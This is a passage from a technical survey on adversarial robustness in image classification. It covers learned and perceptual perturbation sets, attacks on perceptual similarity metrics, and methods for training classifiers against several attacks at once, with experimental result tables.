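$$d(x',\tilde x)\le\delta$$

where d is a distance such as mean squared error. A set containing every possible image would pass, so there is also a sufficient likelihood property. It requires random codes from the ball to give the real altered image a high enough average probability:

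$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\big[p(\tilde x|u,x)\big]\ge\delta$$

They prove that a well-trained CVAE has both properties. Suppose the expectation in the training objective is at least R and the KL divergence is at most half the sum of some constants K_i, one for each dimension of the code. Let r be the radius that holds a share 1−α of a standard normal distribution, and m the number of pixel values. Then the ball contains a code whose image is close to x̃:

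$$\varepsilon=Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i},\qquad \|g(z,x)-\tilde x\|_2^2\le-\frac{2R+m\log 2\pi}{1-\alpha}$$

B is a constant that depends on the K_i. As training approaches its theoretical optimum, the error bound goes to zero and ε goes to r. The bound on the average error over random codes is larger by a factor that grows exponentially with r and the K_i. Real autoencoders don't reach the optimum, so the errors measured on test images are more informative than the bounds.

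Neither property limits how bad the worst image in the set can be. Wong and Kolter give the example of a function that is close to zero on average but has an arbitrarily high spike at one point. A generator could likewise produce sensible images for nearly all codes and nonsense for a few, and an attacker's search may well find those few. It is therefore still unproven that every image in a learned S(x) keeps its label, as the previous section requires.

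They also tried the method on handwritten digits with changes that do have a formula. For rotated, rescaled and moved digits, the best match in the learned set had an error of 0.11, against 0.54 for a random member. One altered version of each training digit was enough for this accuracy. For ℓ∞ noise, the best match had an error of 0.27 and a random member 0.32, so searching the set hardly helped. The method seems to suit structured changes much better than independent noise on each pixel.

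### Attacking and training in the code space

An attacker uses projected gradient descent to search the codes, just as Kaufmann and colleagues use it to search their hidden variables. In a worked example by Locus Lab, the research group behind the method, this search blurs a photograph of a frog until an ordinary classifier labels it a cat. A defender can use the same search for adversarial training, or draw random codes to generate extra training images.

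In the main experiment, the CVAE learned twelve corruptions of CIFAR-10 images at their highest severity, including fog, snow, motion blur and pixelation. This took 22 hours on one graphics card, and adversarial training took another 28. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers trained in several ways. The attacks in the last two columns search the learned set within a radius that contains 50% or 75% of the encoded corruptions.

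| Training | Clean | The twelve corruptions | Three new corruptions | Attack, ε = 3.9 | Attack, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Corrupted images | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random codes | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Attacked codes | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

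Training on the learned set beat training on the corrupted images in every column, probably because the generator also produces mixtures and in-between versions of the corruptions. Searching for the worst code during training gave about the same accuracy on ordinary corruptions as using random codes, but higher accuracy under attack, by 12 percentage points at the larger radius.

The attacks in these columns are weaker than they look. Corruptions lie at different distances from the origin of the code space, and a ball of radius 5 leaves out frost, fog, snow, elastic warps and glass blur. The 66.1% at radius 3.9 therefore does not measure robustness to adversarial snow or fog. The model trained on the full set, which has a radius of 28.

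Wong and Kolter's second dataset shows about a thousand real scenes, each under 25 kinds of lighting. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as wood or fabric. Under the worst lighting in the full learned set, a model trained with one fixed lighting angle labelled 14.9% of pixels correctly. Training on all the photographs raised this to 27.1%, and adversarial training in the code space raised it to 35.4%. Under ordinary changes of lighting, training on all the photographs did better than adversarial training, with 45.2% against 41.7%. At the full radius, some attacks cast shadows dark enough to hide objects, so the set probably included some images that nobody could label.

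### Changes that are missing from the data

A learned set covers changes like those in its training pairs, and there is little reason to expect more. The three new corruptions in the table (Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) come from the same broad categories as the twelve in training, and the test applied them without searching for the worst case. The attacks in the table search for the worst case, but only within the set used to train the defence. If the generator cannot produce some kind of change, neither training nor testing within the set will reveal that.

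A learned set is more realistic than an ℓp ball, but it is still a known set, and an attacker who is free to invent new changes can go outside it. It helps most when a defender can collect examples of a change but can't describe it with a formula, as with lighting or weather.

Having to collect pairs is a restriction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes related work that uses generative networks to learn a natural source of variation in the data. According to Wong and Kolter, the network in an early version of this approach learned to translate images from one dataset into the style of another, which requires no matched pairs. However, this gives less control over what the network learns to change.

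Other researchers have applied formal verification to learned sets. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) joins the generator to the classifier and uses a verification program to try to prove that the answer is right for every code in the ball. Such a proof covers every input the generator can produce from the ball, but no others. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes a benchmark of this kind with sheared handwritten digits.

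Recent work often starts from a large image generator already trained on ordinary images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) takes the autoencoder from one such generator, a diffusion model, and searches for codes that decode to images classifiers get wrong. The decoder tends to produce smooth changes that resemble natural image content rather than pixel noise, so the attacker needs no examples of altered images.

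*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) applies the idea to systems that draw a road map from a car's cameras. The attack finds the code that reproduces a real driving scene, then searches nearby codes for the scene that most damages the map. To keep the search realistic, it gives the generator the road layout as an input, which should hold the layout fixed, and adds a loss term that steers the changes towards shadows and road texture. The layout is also the correct answer, so the layout input addresses the labelling problem, provided that the generator follows it.

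*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains against a distribution over changes instead of a set with a fixed boundary. Its generator takes an image and its label and outputs a mean change and a spread for every pixel, and training draws random attacks from these. This is relevant to how to weight different attacks, but the image experiments described use handwritten digits and pixel noise, a much narrower family of changes than weather or lighting.

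Attacks made with a realistic generator can still be conspicuous. Fazlija and colleagues tested attacks with human raters, and three of the six that failed used diffusion models. The team had expected those three to do better than attacks that only change colours.

### Allowing every change that looks small

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) aim for a set that does not depend on examples of each change. They start from an ideal distance d*(x, x′), which measures how different two images look to a person. The ideal set contains every image that people cannot tell apart from the original. Nobody can compute d*, so they replace it with LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), a distance that other researchers introduced in 2018.

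LPIPS compares what happens inside an image classifier when it processes each of the two images. Every layer of the classifier outputs a grid of activations, with several numbers (channels) at each position. LPIPS rescales the numbers at each position to have length 1, divides each layer by the square root of its grid size, and joins all the layers into one long list φ(x). The distance is the straight-line distance between the two lists:

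$$\phi(x)=\left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1h_1}},\dots,\frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_Lh_L}}\right),\qquad d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

where ĝ_l(x) are the rescaled activations of layer l, and w_l and h_l are the width and height of its grid. The original LPIPS also weights the channels to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out. They call the resulting set, {x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε}, the neural perceptual threat model.

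To test whether the distance matches human perception, they showed people an original and an attacked image for one second each, with a short blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers for seven attacks at three budgets each. The share of "different" answers correlated strongly with LPIPS computed from the activations of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier (r = 0.94). The correlation uses averages for each attack and budget, so LPIPS could still be badly wrong on individual images, which an attacker can search for.

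### Searching and training within a perceptual distance

The search is harder than in an ℓp ball because a neural network now defines the boundary. Laidlaw and colleagues built two attacks. Perceptual projected gradient descent chooses each step to raise the loss as much as possible while moving the activations by at most η. If J is the matrix of derivatives of φ with respect to the pixels, the best small step points in the direction

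$$\delta\;\propto\;(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla_x L$$

The inverse gives more weight to pixel changes that raise the loss but barely change the activations. Computing it exactly would take too much computation, so the attack approximates both this step and the projection back into the set.

The Lagrangian perceptual attack, or LPA, replaces the boundary with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\;L(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2-\varepsilon\big)$$

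The penalty is zero inside the set and grows with the distance outside it. The attack tries different values of λ, because a small λ lets the image leave the set and a large one restricts the search too much.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a classifier on images from a faster version of LPA. This version skips the search over λ and the final projection, so its images sometimes fall outside the allowed set, which matters less in training than in a test. The perceptual distance can be computed with a fixed AlexNet or with the classifier itself, in which case the allowed set changes as the classifier learns.

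The table shows accuracies on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The budgets come from the human study, so the five ordinary attacks are about equally visible. PAT used none of these five in training, whereas the model in the third row was trained on all of them, with one picked at random at each step.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColor | Union of the five | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
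| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| All five, at random | 78.6% | 38.3% | 26.4% | 61.3% | 1.4% | 32.5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| PAT, own activations | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 55.9% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

This result was striking at the time because a single model withstood warps, recolouring and pixel noise without training on any of them. PAT's lead was smaller on CIFAR-10, where Laidlaw and colleagues had enough compute for a stronger baseline that trains on whichever attack is most damaging. The baseline reached 21.4% union accuracy and 84.0% clean accuracy. PAT with AlexNet reached 27.8% union accuracy but only 71.6% clean accuracy. When PAT used the activations of the model being trained, it scored 21.9%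 and 82.4%, about the same as the baseline, and took roughly a quarter of the training time.

PAT generalises to these attacks largely because its perturbation set nearly contains theirs. Laidlaw and colleagues found that almost every image vulnerable to an ℓ2 attack or a warp was also vulnerable to LPA. Equally visible attacks have similar LPIPS distances but very different ℓp sizes, so an ℓp ball large enough for all of them would be far too large to train on.

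This also indicates that the method can fail on changes that are easy to see but leave the label unchanged, such as a sticker or a layer of snow. These changes may have a large LPIPS distance and so can fall outside the set, which Laidlaw and colleagues designed for changes that people can't see.

PAT doesn't make a model robust to its own perturbation set either. LPA reduces the accuracy of the best model in the table to 2.4%, and that of the best CIFAR-10 model to 9.8%. PAT's better scores on the five ordinary attacks come from partial robustness to a wide range of perturbations.

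### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS relies on an ordinary neural network, so small changes to the pixels can distort the distance it computes. If an invisible change produces a large distance, the perturbation set leaves out an image that it should contain. If two very different images are assigned a small distance, the set may contain an image with another label.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how easily an attacker can reverse a metric's rankings. They used 12,227 cases in which every human judge had agreed on which of two distorted images looked more like a reference. They then altered the closer image to make the metric rank it as the more distant one. Projected gradient descent reversed 78% of the rankings on which LPIPS with AlexNet had agreed with people, changing pixels by at most about 4 levels on the 0–255 scale. Changing a single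 pixel reversed 82%, though the images were only 64 by 64 pixels. Gradient descent reversed only 24% of the rankings for plain ℓ2 distance, even though ℓ2 matches human judgement less well.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, showed the first kind of harm in the setting that matters for PAT. They searched for ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.05, or about 13 levels, that maximise LPIPS. The distance rose above 0.5 on nearly all ImageNet-100 test images. They expected people to notice a change at that level, but they describe these changes as nearly imperceptible. A perceptual set with a budget of 0.5 would exclude these altered images.

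Ghazanfari and colleagues then attacked PAT models on CIFAR-10 with a limit based on R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS that they had adversarially trained. With this limit, the AlexNet variant's accuracy fell from 9.8% to 0.2% under LPA and from 26.6% to 4.3% under the perceptual gradient attack. They concluded that stronger attacks easily break PAT. The comparison is not quite fair, because both limits were 0.5 and R-LPIPS gives much smaller values for the same change. The new limit may therefore allow larger changes. PAT was also already weak against LPA. But if the new images do look unchanged to people, as Ghazanfari and colleagues report, PAT's set was missing changes it should have covered.

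Attacks on filters for pornographic images provide evidence of the second kind of harm. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) built filters that give each picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. They then altered unsafe pictures by at most 8 levels per colour value to bring them closer to safe ones. The filter that used DreamSim, a leading perceptual metric, caught 95.6% of the unsafe pictures before the attack and 5.4% after it, because most of them were now closer to a safe picture than to an unsafe one under that metric. A perceptual ball around a safe picture could in principle include an unsafe picture for the same reason.

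### Building a distance that is harder to fool

*E-LPIPS* (2019) proposed an early remedy, which was to average LPIPS over many random shifts, flips, rescalings and colour changes of the two images. This helps only to a degree. Ghildyal and Liu combined a warp with pixel noise to fool ordinary LPIPS, and the strongest version of their attack still reversed 33% of the rankings on which E-LPIPS had agreed with people.

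R-LPIPS uses adversarial training on the human judgements. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) goes further and builds the metric from layers that cannot increase the distance between inputs, so a small ℓ2 change to an image can change the network's output only by a correspondingly small amount. This provably limits how much an attacker can alter the metric's value within an ℓ2 ball.

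Croce and colleagues started instead from CLIP, a large network that turns pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers. They trained it further so that an attacked image keeps nearly the same list as the original had in the unmodified network:

$$\min_{\phi}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The table shows how often each metric matches human judgements of which of two images is closer to a reference. NIGHTS contains large synthetic images that differ in features such as pose and shape, and BAPPS contains small image patches with distortions. The ℓ∞ budget is 4/255 and the ℓ2 budget is 3.

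| Metric | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, ℓ∞ attack | NIGHTS, ℓ2 attack | BAPPS | BAPPS, ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% | 30.2% |

On NIGHTS, Robust CLIP is a large advance, and making it robust barely reduced its performance. Before any tuning on human judgements, adversarial training even raised CLIP's agreement with people from 87.2% to 90.6%. On BAPPS, attacks still succeed most of the time, whereas guessing between the two images would be right 50% of the time. BAPPS is arguably the closer match to adversarial changes, because it covers distortions of one image rather than differences in pose or shape.

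Robust metrics also still depend on a hand-written set of changes, which they were meant to replace. Croce and colleagues trained theirs against ℓ∞ changes, and LipSim's guarantee covers an ℓ2 ball. Croce and colleagues' metric scored well against ℓ2 attacks, which they used as a stand-in for attacks unseen in training. This is encouraging, but an ℓ2 attack still changes pixels independently. In Ghildyal and Liu's tests, image warps alone reversed 41% of LPIPS's correct rankings, and a metric trained only on pixel noise may have a similar weakness. Croce and colleagues tested their metric on comparing, retrieving and filtering images. These tests don't show how well a classifier would generalise if it trained on a set defined by robust CLIP.

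Researchers have become more careful about what a perceptual score can show. *RAID* (2025), a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports an average LPIPS of 0.40 for changes of up to 32 levels, which it describes as clearly measurable. Ghazanfari and colleagues' nearly invisible changes scored above 0.5. The comparison is rough because implementations of LPIPS differ, but it suggests that a fixed LPIPS budget can admit a visible change and exclude a nearly invisible one. *RAID* treats a low score only as evidence of low measured distortion and doesn't claim that people would miss the change. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures because individual measures disagree on attacked images and an attacker can optimise against any one of them.

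## Which attacks should a defence be trained on?

Perceptual adversarial training searches one wide set of changes, so the defender never has to choose between kinds of change. A defender who starts from a list of separate attacks, such as pixel noise, warps and recolouring, has to decide how often to train on each, which is the simplest form of choosing a distribution over attacks. The choice also affects how much computation training needs. A ten-step search needs ten gradient computations per image, and running a second such attack on the same image doubles that.

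### Dividing training among known attacks

MAX and AVG are two training objectives that Tramèr and Boneh proposed in 2019. If Aᵢ(x) is the image that attack i finds when it starts from x, the trainer minimises one of

$$L_{\text{MAX}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i L(\theta,A_i(x),y)\Big],\qquad L_{\text{AVG}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,A_i(x),y)\Big]$$

Suppose a model's loss on one photograph is 0.2 under pixel noise, 2.0 under a warp and 0.5 under recolouring. With MAX, the model trains only on the warped version, which has the highest loss. With AVG, it trains on all three versions and minimises their mean loss, which is 0.9. MAX is the natural objective for union accuracy, and AVG for average accuracy. Both require running every attack on every image.

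Picking one attack at random for each batch of images takes less compute, because each image needs only one search. Over many batches every attack gets an equal share of the training, so the objective is the same as AVG's on average.

Dai and colleagues compared the three methods by training CIFAR-10 models from scratch on ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and ReColor attacks, then testing them on the same four.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy | Union accuracy | Training time |
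|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61 hours |
| AVG | 87.8% | 54.5% | 30.4% | 52 hours |
| One random attack per batch | 86.3% | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13 hours |

Random sampling did as well as AVG in a quarter of the time, so there is little reason to use AVG. MAX had almost the same average accuracy but a union accuracy about 7 percentage points higher. It took more than four times as long as random sampling and lost 2 points of clean accuracy, but it may still be worth using if attackers can try every attack on the list. The training times are counted only up to each model's best epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images), so the difference in time between MAX and AVG partly reflects when each reached that epoch.

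Croce and Hein proposed a compromise in 2022, which keeps to one attack per batch but favours the attacks that the model currently handles worst. They designed it for ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and Dai and colleagues extended it to other kinds. The probability of choosing attack i is

$$P(A_i)=\frac{\mathrm{err}(A_i)}{\sum_j \mathrm{err}(A_j)}$$

where err(Aᵢ) is a running average of the model's loss on recent batches that used attack i. With running errors of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, the total is 1.8 and the probabilities are 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. If training then reduces the second error to 0.3 and leaves the others alone, the total falls to 1.2 and the probabilities become 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The rule costs almost nothing, because training computes these losses anyway.

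Error-proportional sampling doesn't match MAX on union accuracy, however. Dai and colleagues also updated a model in stages as they added attacks to the list. After the last stage, with all four attacks, union accuracy was 29.4% with error-proportional sampling and 36.0% with MAX. That stage took 2.3 hours with error-proportional sampling and 8.5 hours with MAX. MAX is probably more accurate because it finds the worst attack for each image, whereas the sampling rule uses only how well each attack does on average. The rule also works poorly when an attack's budget is too large for any model to withstand. The error under that attack stays high however long the model trains, so the attack keeps taking up the largest share of the batches.

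Maini, Wong and Kolter moved the choice inside the search in 2020. As Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, describe the method, the attacker tries one step of PGD for each of the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, keeps the result with the highest loss, and repeats from there:

$$x^{t+1}=\arg\max_{x'\in\{x^{t+1}_{\infty},\,x^{t+1}_{2},\,x^{t+1}_{1}\}}L(\theta,x',y)$$

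Here each candidate is the image after one step and projection for that norm. MAX finishes all three searches before comparing them, so it can miss images that a search reaches only by switching norms. The combined step, called multi-steepest descent (MSD), requires every attack to change pixel values directly, so it doesn't extend easily to warps or snow, whose searches run over other variables.

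Maini and colleagues found that MSD beat both MAX and AVG in their own tests. It was less reliable when Ibrahim and colleagues used it to train a different, simpler network on MNIST. That model scored 19.3% against ℓ∞ PGD and 1.5% against the ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, some of which don't use gradients. On CIFAR-10, with the same network design as Maini and colleagues, the two scores were 45.8% and 42.8%.

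In *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021) train a second network, the Meta Noise Generator, to produce the classifier's training examples. The generator takes an image and outputs random noise to add to it. Through meta-learning, it learns to produce noise that, once the classifier has trained on it, lowers the classifier's error under several different attacks. The classifier also learns to give the same label to differently altered versions of an image. The method is meant to give robustness to several attacks at once, though Kaufmann and colleagues later tested it on unseen attacks too.

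### Attacks that conflict

In a simple statistical model with two classes, +1 and −1, Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one attack can reduce robustness to another. Training on every known attack is therefore not obviously the best policy.

Each input in the model has one strong feature, which equals the label most of the time, and many weak features. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. One weak feature is nearly useless by itself, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99% of the time.

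An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature by that amount against the label. This moves the mean of their sum from 300 to −300 but barely changes the strong feature, so a model can resist the attack by relying on the strong feature alone. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2, so a model can resist this attack by relying on the weak features.

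No model can resist both attacks. After the ℓ∞ attack, an input with label +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input with label −1 has the same distribution after the ℓ1 attack, which turns its strong feature to +1 and leaves its weak features pointing to −1. If a model answers +1 on a share q of such inputs, it gets q of the first kind right and only 1 − q of the second. The same holds with the labels swapped, so average accuracy over the two attacks cannot exceed 50%, which is no better than guessing.

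This is the same problem of overlapping sets as with the handwritten 3 and 5. The proof shows that two attacks can be impossible to resist together even if each is easy to resist alone. It doesn't show that this happens with photographs. People can usually still name the object in a photograph after a little noise or a slight warp, so a better model might resist both changes too.

Current models show signs of conflict between attacks. Ibrahim and colleagues used AVG to train a CIFAR-10 model on clean images and three attacks, including ℓ∞ PGD. It scored 34.4% against ℓ∞ PGD, whereas a model trained on ℓ∞ PGD alone scored 47.3%. The model trained on three attacks was also worse overall, with a union accuracy of 14.2% over all the attacks in the test, compared with 16.9% for the other model.

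Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, measured such effects between pairs of attacks. They took a CIFAR-10 model already trained against ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned it on eleven attacks in turn, for three epochs each. After each stage they recorded the change in accuracy under all eleven. The 121 changes averaged a loss of 1.3 percentage points. Training on Gabor noise improved accuracy under many other attacks, but training on JPEG or Wood reduced accuracy under many. The effects were often lopsided. For example, training on ℓ∞ attacks improved accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, but training on ℓ2 attacks reduced accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Part of the loss may come from unstable early training rather than a real conflict between attacks, because three epochs is a short time and training on a few of the attacks even reduced accuracy under those same attacks.

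Wang and colleagues also give an argument for switching attacks often. Let R be the average worst-case loss over two attacks, and suppose that training on one of them moves the model's weights by Δθ. For small moves, the change in R is at most about

$$\Delta R\;\lesssim\;-\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where ψ is the angle between the direction that most reduces R and the direction that most reduces the loss under the attack in training, and λ measures how sharply R curves. If the two directions roughly agree, the first term is a gain that grows in proportion to the distance moved. The second is a possible loss that grows with its square. A long run of batches on one attack can therefore undo its own benefit to the average, while a short run is less likely to.

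### Sampling by what helps overall

Wang and colleagues' own method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), chooses attacks by how much training on them helps, whereas error-proportional sampling uses only the model's current error on each attack. The reward for attack v has two parts. The first is how fast the model's loss under v has been falling, measured as the slope of the logarithm of the loss over recent batches that used v. An attack that no model can learn to resist therefore gets little reward, even if the loss is high.

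The second part assigns v a share of the changes in loss under the other attacks. Suppose that between two batches of Snow the trainer ran four batches of Wood and six of Gabor, and the Snow loss rose from 1.0 to 1.2. The logarithm of 1.0/1.2 is −0.18. Wood made up 40% of the batches, so it gets 40% of this value, or −0.07, and Gabor gets the other 60%, or −0.11. A single interval isn't enough to tell which attack raised the loss, but over many intervals with different mixtures, the more harmful attack should accumulate the lower score.

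The probability of choosing v is then proportional to

$$w_v\left(e^{\alpha R_v}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}\right)$$

where R_v is the reward, N_v is the number of times the trainer has already chosen v, and w_v is a weight that the defender sets. The constant α controls how strongly the rewards count. The square root favours attacks that have had few turns, so that their rewards don't go out of date. It comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to learn which slot machines pay best while playing them.

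The test used 21 attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise, an attack bounded by perceptual distance, and 17 from Kaufmann and colleagues' collection. Every method fine-tuned the same robust model for ten epochs. The table gives weighted average accuracies, including results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos.

| Choice of attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
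| No fine-tuning | 33.5% | 16.6% | 40.2% | – |
| Fixed order | 51.2% | 27.1% | 53.0% | 2,375 s |
| Random | 51.4% | 27.5% | 55.9% | 2,387 s |
| In proportion to error | 51.5% | 27.6% | 56.3% | 2,391 s |
| AVG | 51.5% | 27.4% | 56.3% | 47,241 s |
| CAS | 51.8% | 28.0% | 57.8% | 2,408 s |

CAS came first on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 its lead over the next best method was about the size of the variation between repeated runs. Its lead on SVHN was clearer, at 1.4 percentage points. Removing the part of the reward that accounts for other attacks lowered its score by 2.0 points on SVHN and 0.4 on each of the other two. AVG again did no better than the methods that need little computation, this time using 20 times as much. On MultiRobustBench, a separate benchmark that tests attacks at several strengths, Madaan and colleagues' noise generator beat CAS by 63.5 to 61.1 on the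 same network, but needed about 12 times as much computation.

The weights w_v, which reflect the defender's guess about which attacks matter, had a larger effect than most of the sampling rules. In the main CIFAR-10 test, each of the three ℓp attacks had a weight of 6 and each of the other attacks had a weight of 1. When Wang and colleagues raised the ℓp weight from 1 to 12, average accuracy rose from 50.4% to 53.2% under ℓp attacks and fell from 53.0% to 49.2% under the others.

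In the main experiments on CAS, the model trains on all 21 attacks before being tested on them. The paper calls CAS a defence against "unforeseen" attacks, meaning attacks that were missing from the model's first round of training. An earlier version, *Generalizing Robustness from $\ell_p$ to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, calls them "newly considered attack types", which describes this setup more accurately.

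In a side experiment, Wang and colleagues added the non-ℓp attacks to CIFAR-10 fine-tuning in six groups and tracked accuracy on every group, including those not yet added. Overall average accuracy rose steadily, but accuracy on two of the groups improved clearly only once the model trained on them. Adding the fourth group (Edge, Fog and Texture) slightly reduced accuracy on the fifth (Prison, Whirlpool and Polkadot), which the model had not yet trained on. Training on more attacks therefore improves coverage of those attacks but doesn't reliably protect against new ones.

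### Making the losses equal

Ibrahim and colleagues tried to get more robustness from training on a few attacks. They used risk extrapolation (REx), a method from research on training models on data from several sources so that they work on data from a new one. They treated each attack as a source. To check that this was reasonable, they trained a network to identify which attack had produced an altered image. It was right 45% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

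REx adds a penalty to AVG for uneven results:

$$L_{\text{REx}}=L_{\text{AVG}}+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}[L(\theta,A_i(x),y)]\big)$$

REx computes the variance over the training attacks, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one model has losses of 0.2 and 1.0 under two attacks, and another has 0.5 and 0.8. The first model has the lower AVG loss, with a mean of 0.60 against 0.65. The variances are 0.16 and 0.0225, so with β = 1 the REx losses are 0.76 and about 0.67, and the second model has the lower loss.

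If a model's loss is the same under every training attack, attackers gain nothing by switching between them. Ibrahim and colleagues hoped that such a model would also withstand more extreme shifts, beyond the training attacks. There was reason to doubt this, because methods that equalise losses often fail to beat plain averaging on ordinary data, and adversarial training constantly changes the attacked images as the model learns.

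Their AVG and AVG + REx models were trained on clean images, ℓ∞ PGD, ℓ∞ DeepFool and the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack. The MSD model with REx switched to clean images and PGD under the three norms, because the penalty needs several separate losses. The "held-out ℓp attacks" in the table are stronger versions of PGD and DeepFool, and AutoAttack with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits. None of the models were trained on these attacks, or on ReColor or StAdv.

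| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean | Union of held-out ℓp attacks | ReColor | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ PGD alone | 80.8% | 28.9% | 50.5% | 12.1% |
| AVG | 80.0% | 16.9% | 24.5% | 4.0% |
| AVG + REx | 76.8% | 27.9% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| MSD | 78.6% | 27.4% | 56.0% | 17.6% |
| MSD + REx | 77.4% | 30.3% | 58.2% | 22.7% |

REx raised the AVG model's union accuracy on the held-out ℓp attacks by 11 percentage points, but only to about the level of a model trained on ℓ∞ PGD alone. ReColor and StAdv are better tests of generalisation because they are new types of change. On StAdv, AVG with REx scored 31.8%, well over twice the ℓ∞ model's score. With only two such attacks, the comparison is encouraging but far from showing that the benefit extends to unseen attacks in general.

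A variance penalty can also fall because the model gets worse on an easy attack, since this makes the losses more equal just as improving on a hard attack does. On MNIST, REx raised union accuracy on the attacks the AVG model had not trained on from 3.4% to 25.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 90.0% and accuracy under ℓ1 attacks from 90.3% to 72.6%. Ibrahim and colleagues added the penalty only after the model's accuracy on the training attacks had levelled off or peaked, and on CIFAR-10 the benefit for MSD depended heavily on when they added it.

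### Rehearsing with a missing attack

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Invariance Defense Towards Generalizable Robustness to Unknown Adversarial Attacks*, imitate the arrival of a new attack during training. Their pool contains four attacks: PGD and MIM, a variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next, each in one version that aims for a particular wrong class and one that accepts any. In every round, the trainer holds one attack back and computes the loss on the other three. It takes a trial step on a copy of the model to reduce that loss, then tests the copy on the attack it held back. The update to the real model reduces both losses together:

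$$\min_\theta\; J'(\theta)+J''\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla J'(\theta)\big)$$

J′ is the loss on the three attacks, J″ is the loss on the one held back, and α is the size of the trial step. For a small step, this is approximately

$$J'(\theta)+J''(\theta)-\alpha\,\nabla J''(\theta)\cdot\nabla J'(\theta)$$

The first two terms are ordinary training on all four attacks. The third favours weights for which the two gradients point the same way, so a step that helps against the three attacks also helps against the fourth. This directly addresses the conflicts that Wang and colleagues measured.

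The loss J also compares a student network, which processes the attacked image, with a fixed teacher network, which was trained on clean images and processes the original. The student learns to match the teacher's internal features and to give the right label. On most of the datasets, the teacher also has a decoder that turns features back into an image. The student's features have to decode to an image that the teacher processes in the same way as the original.

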